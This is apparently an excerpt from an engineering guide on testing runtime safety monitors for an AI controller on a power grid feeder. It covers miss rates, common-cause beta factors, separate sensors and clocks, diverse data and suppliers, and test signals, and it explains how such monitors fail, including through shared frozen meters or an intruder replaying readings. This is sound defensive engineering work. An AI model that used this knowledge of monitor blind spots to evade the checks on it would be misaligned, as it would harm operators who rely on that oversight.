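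Engineers should first run the controller without the monitor, then repeat the failed runs with it, as Terrosi and colleagues did with their simulated car. A false alarm early in a repeated run could prevent the failure the engineers want to study. For example, a needless handover on the feeder at 9 a.m. could leave the batteries with a different charge and prevent a failure at 2 p.m. Engineers can avoid this by recording alarms but delaying any handover until the last moment when it would still prevent harm, and counting any later alarm as a miss.

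This method leaves out any harm the monitor itself causes, such as by blocking a command that the feeder needed. Engineers should therefore run the scenarios again with the monitor fully active from the start.

### Counting misses among failures

Suppose engineers run 500 simulations with corrupted commands. The controller fails in 200 of them, and the monitor misses 10 of those failures, or 5%. In another 500 simulations, they freeze the readings from a meter that both the controller and the monitor use. The controller fails in 100 of these, and the monitor misses 50, or 50%. The conditional miss rate excludes the other 700 runs because it counts only runs in which the controller fails.

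Across all runs, the monitor missed 60 of 300 failures, or 20%. This rate depends on how many runs of each kind the engineers chose. If frozen meters cause a fifth of controller failures in service, the correct average is 14%, as in the earlier example, and if they cause three-tenths, it is 18.5%. Maintenance records are probably the best source for these shares, but they cover faults from before the AI controller was installed, so the utility should calculate the average miss rate for a range of shares.

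As in ordinary detector tests, 59 independent cases without a miss support a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence, but here every case must be a controller failure. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no misses would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The requirement rises with each miss:

| Misses | Controller failures needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

A good monitor can easily fail the smallest of these tests, which requires it to catch 59 failures without a miss. A monitor with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of passing. Engineers should decide on the number of failures in advance, because if they keep adding runs until the result looks good, the stated confidence no longer holds. They also need about 60 failures for each important shared cause. If only three of 60 failures involved frozen meters, engineers would learn little about how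 well the monitor catches that problem.

At one failure per 1,000 feeder-days, it would take about 160 simulated years of ordinary operation on one feeder to produce 59 failures. Deliberate disturbances produce them much faster. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) describes a hypothetical test of 100,000 images in which the model makes a safety-related error on only about 200, and the monitor detects 85 of those. The observed detection rate is 42.5%, but the paper claims only that the rate is at least about 30%, because it uses a 99.99% confidence level. At 95% confidence, the same data would support a rate of at least about 37%.

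A monitor with a low conditional miss rate is still inadequate if it constantly interrupts a controller that is working well. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures. Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it, residual hazard is how far it still falls short of a perfect system, and availability cost is the useful operation lost to the monitor's interventions. Suppose the 1,000 feeders have one controller failure a day, and the monitor misses 14% of failures and raises false alarms on 2% of normal days. Each day, the monitor would prevent an average of 0.86 failures, leave 0.14, and cause about 20 needless handovers. Safety gain is negative if the monitor's interventions cause more harm than they prevent.

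The utility has to repeat the test whenever the vendor retrains the controller. In the easiest traffic, the monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' car prevented 76% of the crashes that an earlier version of the controller would have caused, but only 57% for a later version. Averaged over all traffic levels, the later version crashed less often than the earlier one without the monitor (0.42 times per kilometre instead of 0.60) but more often with it (0.174 instead of 0.154). Combining the later version's crash rate without the monitor with the monitor's results for the earlier version would have given a prediction of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, which is 39% too low.

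### The beta factor and its limits

Engineers who design industrial safety systems usually describe shared failures with a beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If a component fails with probability *Q*, the common-cause part is β*Q* and the independent part is (1 − β)*Q*.

Suppose two identical voltage meters are each faulty 1% of the time, and β is 10%. Both are faulty with probability

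0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.11%

If the meters' faults were independent, the figure would be 0.01%. Almost all of the risk therefore comes from the common cause, even though it accounts for only a tenth of each meter's faults.

The international standard IEC 61508 includes a checklist of about 40 questions for estimating β. According to Hauge and colleagues, the checklist gives values of 0.5% to 5% for logic units and 1% to 10% for sensors and for equipment such as valves. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six installations and estimated higher values of 11% to 20% for valves, fire dampers, detectors and transmitters, compared with 5% to 7% in an industry handbook.

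Even these figures are uncertain, because shared failures are rare and there is more than one way to count them. The reports included 54 dangerous failures of level transmitters, 13 of which occurred in three shared events. Depending on the formula, β is 13%, 18% or 24%. The researchers also counted simultaneous failures of devices that did not back each other up, which tends to make the estimates too high for a redundant pair.

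None of these values should be used for a learned controller and its monitor. In the standard, IEC (2010) describes the method as one for "hardware-related" common causes, and it still does in the draft of the next edition (IEC, 2025). Hardware often fails through wear, and two identical meters rarely wear out at the same moment, but two copies of a neural network that receive the same inputs will normally make the same mistake every time. Moving one copy to another building protects it from a fire in the first building but does not change its output.

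In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) scored eight identical processors in a nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown system. The processors were arranged in four pairs, and each pair had its own sensor readings.

| Failure | Hardware β | Software β |
|---|---|---|
| All eight processors together | 0.045 | 0.429 |
| Both processors in one pair | 0.123 | 0.568 |
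| Total | 0.168 | 0.997 |

By this estimate, 17% of hardware failures and nearly all software failures have a common cause. The software values are expert judgements, because data on shared software failures are scarce. The researchers expected identical software to fail together and designed the scoring table to let β reach 0.999, so the software result largely reflects that assumption. For software, they also replaced physical separation in the table with a score for how similar the inputs are, a change that is still useful for a grid monitor.

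Shorthill and colleagues acknowledge that their method applies only to similar components, and a monitor and a controller do different jobs. The overlap between their failures may be small on ordinary days but large in a heatwave. This overlap can also change with each retraining, so a single β would not stay accurate for long.

For a pair of identical components, β is also roughly the chance that the second has failed, given that the first has, which is close to the definition of the conditional miss rate. A vendor that uses a β of 5% from a hardware table would therefore be assuming the result the simulator test is supposed to measure.

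### Separate sensors, clocks and networks

Hauge and colleagues distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor that spreads it to several components. When a meter freezes on the example feeder, the root cause is the fault in the meter, and the coupling factor is that the controller and the monitor both read it. The utility can make the fault rarer by buying a more reliable meter, or remove the coupling by giving the monitor its own.

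**Separate sensors** would help a great deal in the example where frozen meters caused a fifth of controller failures and the monitor missed half of those. If separate meters removed the coupling completely, the conditional miss rate would fall from 14% to 5%. They probably would not, because two meters of the same make share design faults, weather and maintenance staff. Hauge and colleagues suggest a β of 15% for industrial transmitters. If voltage meters behaved similarly, the monitor's meter would also be faulty in 15% of the frozen-meter cases, and the overall miss rate would be about 6.4%. A hardware β is reasonable here because the two meters are similar devices.

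Adding a second set of meters means paying for the meters, their communications and their upkeep at every important location. Different makes of meter would share fewer design faults, but Hauge and colleagues warn that technicians who maintain more kinds of equipment work on each one less often and may make more mistakes. Calibrating the two sets on different dates, with different staff, is cheaper and keeps one person's error from affecting both.

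A monitor can also perform poorly even when its sensors are separate from the controller's. Terrosi and colleagues' monitor used a laser scanner that the controller did not, and it still failed to prevent 24% to 43% of crashes in the easiest traffic.

**A separate clock** removes a fault that can defeat several checks at once. In the earlier example, a stalled substation computer stopped the readings and the clock together, so old readings kept looking fresh. A monitor with its own clock would detect within minutes that the timestamps had stopped advancing. The equipment costs little, but the two clocks will drift apart, so the monitor has to allow for a few seconds' difference. If both clocks take their time from the same satellites, the monitor's clock should be able to run for several hours without the signal. Engineers can test this by stopping the main clock during the hardware trials.

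**One-way data links** let the monitor receive readings but physically prevent it from sending anything back, so an intruder who takes over the monitor's computer cannot reach the controller through the same cable. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend one-way transfer for sending data from control systems to business networks. This expert advice does not specifically address a controller and its monitor, or measure how many joint failures such links prevent.

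A one-way link also prevents the monitor from triggering a handover, so a monitor that does more than warn needs a second path that can carry only that command. The link makes remote updates harder too, and it doesn't protect against false readings because it passes on whatever it receives.

### Different methods, data and suppliers

Pairing a learned check with a physics-based one prevents gaps in training data, such as missing sunny holidays, from causing both to fail. The best evidence comes from Bahi and Masrur's simulation of a feeder, where such checks and a repair program kept voltages within limits despite faulty messages.

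The main burden is keeping the network model correct. If the controller was trained in a simulator based on the utility's records, and the physics-based check uses the same records, a wrong phase label can still cause errors in both. The utility should compare predictions with readings from meters whose data was not used to build either model.

**Different training data** keeps a gap in one dataset from affecting both the monitor and the controller. The monitor could learn from the years when a conventional regulator ran the example feeder, which include dozens of sunny holidays, while the controller learns in a simulator. Splitting one dataset between the two systems would not help, because if the original has no sunny holidays, neither half will have any, and each system will have less data to learn from. Someone has to collect and clean the separate data, however, and records from before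 the AI controller may show battery and tap settings that the feeder no longer uses.

The case for using different data rests mostly on the joint-failure formula, which shows that joint failures are rarer when different conditions are difficult for each system. Engineers can test whether a particular second dataset achieves this by training the monitor on each dataset in turn and comparing the misses on the same controller failures.

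**Using different suppliers** for the two systems removes shared code, shared updates and some of the shared habits of a single development team. In the earlier example, a library update reversed the sign of battery commands for both systems. This is unlikely to happen if only one of them uses the library. However, the utility has to pay for a second contract and for making the two products exchange data, and its staff have to learn both.

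The evidence that buying from different suppliers reduces shared failures is mixed. Language models from the same company tend to share more mistakes, but one pair from different companies shared nearly all of theirs, and in the Knight and Leveson experiment, programs written at two different universities failed on the same inputs. What a product is built from therefore matters more than which company sells it. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to have vendors explain where their AI models come from. A utility should also ask both suppliers which simulator and weather data they used.

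### Control over retraining and known test signals

Controlling retraining prevents one bad dataset or update from changing the controller and the monitor at once. The utility can require at least a month between updating the controller and updating the monitor, and install each update on ten feeders before the other 990. It should also keep the monitor's original baseline, so that a slow change in the controller's behaviour isn't treated as normal.

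This costs little money, but it delays improvements, and an old baseline produces more false alarms as the feeder changes for legitimate reasons. The results from the simulated car are good evidence for testing the pair again after each retraining. They do not show whether a month between updates is long enough, which depends on how quickly faults are discovered. CISA and ASD's ACSC also say operators should control where their training data are stored and who can change them. That is especially important if both systems learn from the same store, since an intruder could corrupt both with one change.

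**Known test signals** can reveal false readings even when all the readings agree with each other. Suppose a small separate program raises or lowers a battery's output by 50 kW at random moments, and gives the sequence to the monitor but not to the controller. If each megawatt changes the nearby voltage by 0.02 p.u., each step should move it by 0.001 p.u. A single step is lost in meter noise, because the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 0.0028 p.u. Over 100 steps, the standard deviation of the average response falls to

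0.0028 / √100 = 0.00028 p.u.

A working meter's average response to the signal would be about 3.5 standard deviations from zero. A frozen meter would show no response, and neither would yesterday's readings replayed by an intruder.

At one step a minute, this takes an hour and 40 minutes, which is too slow for a fault that causes harm within minutes. Larger steps would be quicker but disturb the voltage more and wear the battery faster. The method also misses a meter that always reads 0.01 p.u. too low, because its reading still changes by the right amount. An intruder who obtained the secret sequence could imitate the response. The calculation assumes that customer demand changes little between readings, so the utility would have to measure the real response on its own feeder before relying on it.

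### Why a weaker second detector can be the better one

Adding a second detector is another way to reduce misses. Suppose two detectors watch the example feeder and either one can raise the alarm. Each misses 5% of controller failures and raises false alarms on 2% of normal days. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.25% of failures. But if they use similar methods and the same data, the second might miss 40% of the failures that the first misses, and the joint rate would be

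0.05 × 0.40 = 2%

That is eight times higher, although neither detector has become any worse on its own.

Either detector can also raise a false alarm. If their false alarms are independent, the combined rate is

1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

or about 40 a day across 1,000 feeders instead of 20. If 40% of the second detector's false alarms coincide with the first's, the rate is 3.2%. A detector that adds few new detections therefore also tends to add fewer false alarms, but each one still takes up someone's time.

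The joint miss rate depends only on how the second detector performs on the failures the first one misses. The next table compares four possible second detectors on 10,000 controller failures, of which the first detector misses 500.

| Second detector | Caught out of all 10,000 | Caught out of the 500 | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, similar to the first | 9,500 | 300 | 200 (2%) |
| Strong, independent of the first | 9,500 | 475 | 25 (0.25%) |
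| Weaker, independent of the first | 8,000 | 400 | 100 (1%) |
| Check for frozen readings only | 1,000 | 350 | 150 (1.5%) |

The weaker independent detector misses a fifth of all failures, four times as many as the strong similar one, but adding it to the first detector instead halves the number that get past both. The check for frozen readings misses 90% of failures but is still a better addition than the strong similar detector, because in this example frozen readings account for most of what the first detector misses. Such a simple check may also raise hardly any false alarms.

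The utility should also compare adding a second detector with the free alternative of lowering the first one's threshold. If the scores follow two normal distributions with the same spread, as in the earlier threshold example, lowering the threshold until the first detector has 4% false alarms would reduce its misses from 5% to about 2.6%. Adding the strong similar detector would reduce misses to 2% with somewhat fewer false alarms, an improvement that may not justify buying and maintaining it. Adding the weaker independent detector would reduce misses to 1%.

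For a very disruptive response, such as moving all equipment to a safe state, the utility could require both detectors to agree. If they are independent, this would cut the false alarm rate to 0.04%, but the pair would miss 9.75% of failures.

In the aircraft-landing tests, the monitors overlapped little overall. But on images that the researchers had corrupted, for example with fog or noise, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* found that a monitor designed to predict the model's errors had a negligible effect when added to one that looked for unfamiliar images. The paper also reports that combining a monitor for the system's design limits with one for unfamiliar images reduced the hazard score from 0.202 to 0.127, but with an availability cost of 0.275. Much of this came from rejecting images that the model would have handled correctly.

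Engineers should choose a second detector by testing each candidate on controller failures that the first one misses. If the first detector misses 5% of failures, they will need to simulate about 1,200 to collect 60 misses. The simulations should include every important cause that could make both detectors fail, because a candidate that does well on corrupted commands may still rely on the same frozen meter as the first detector.
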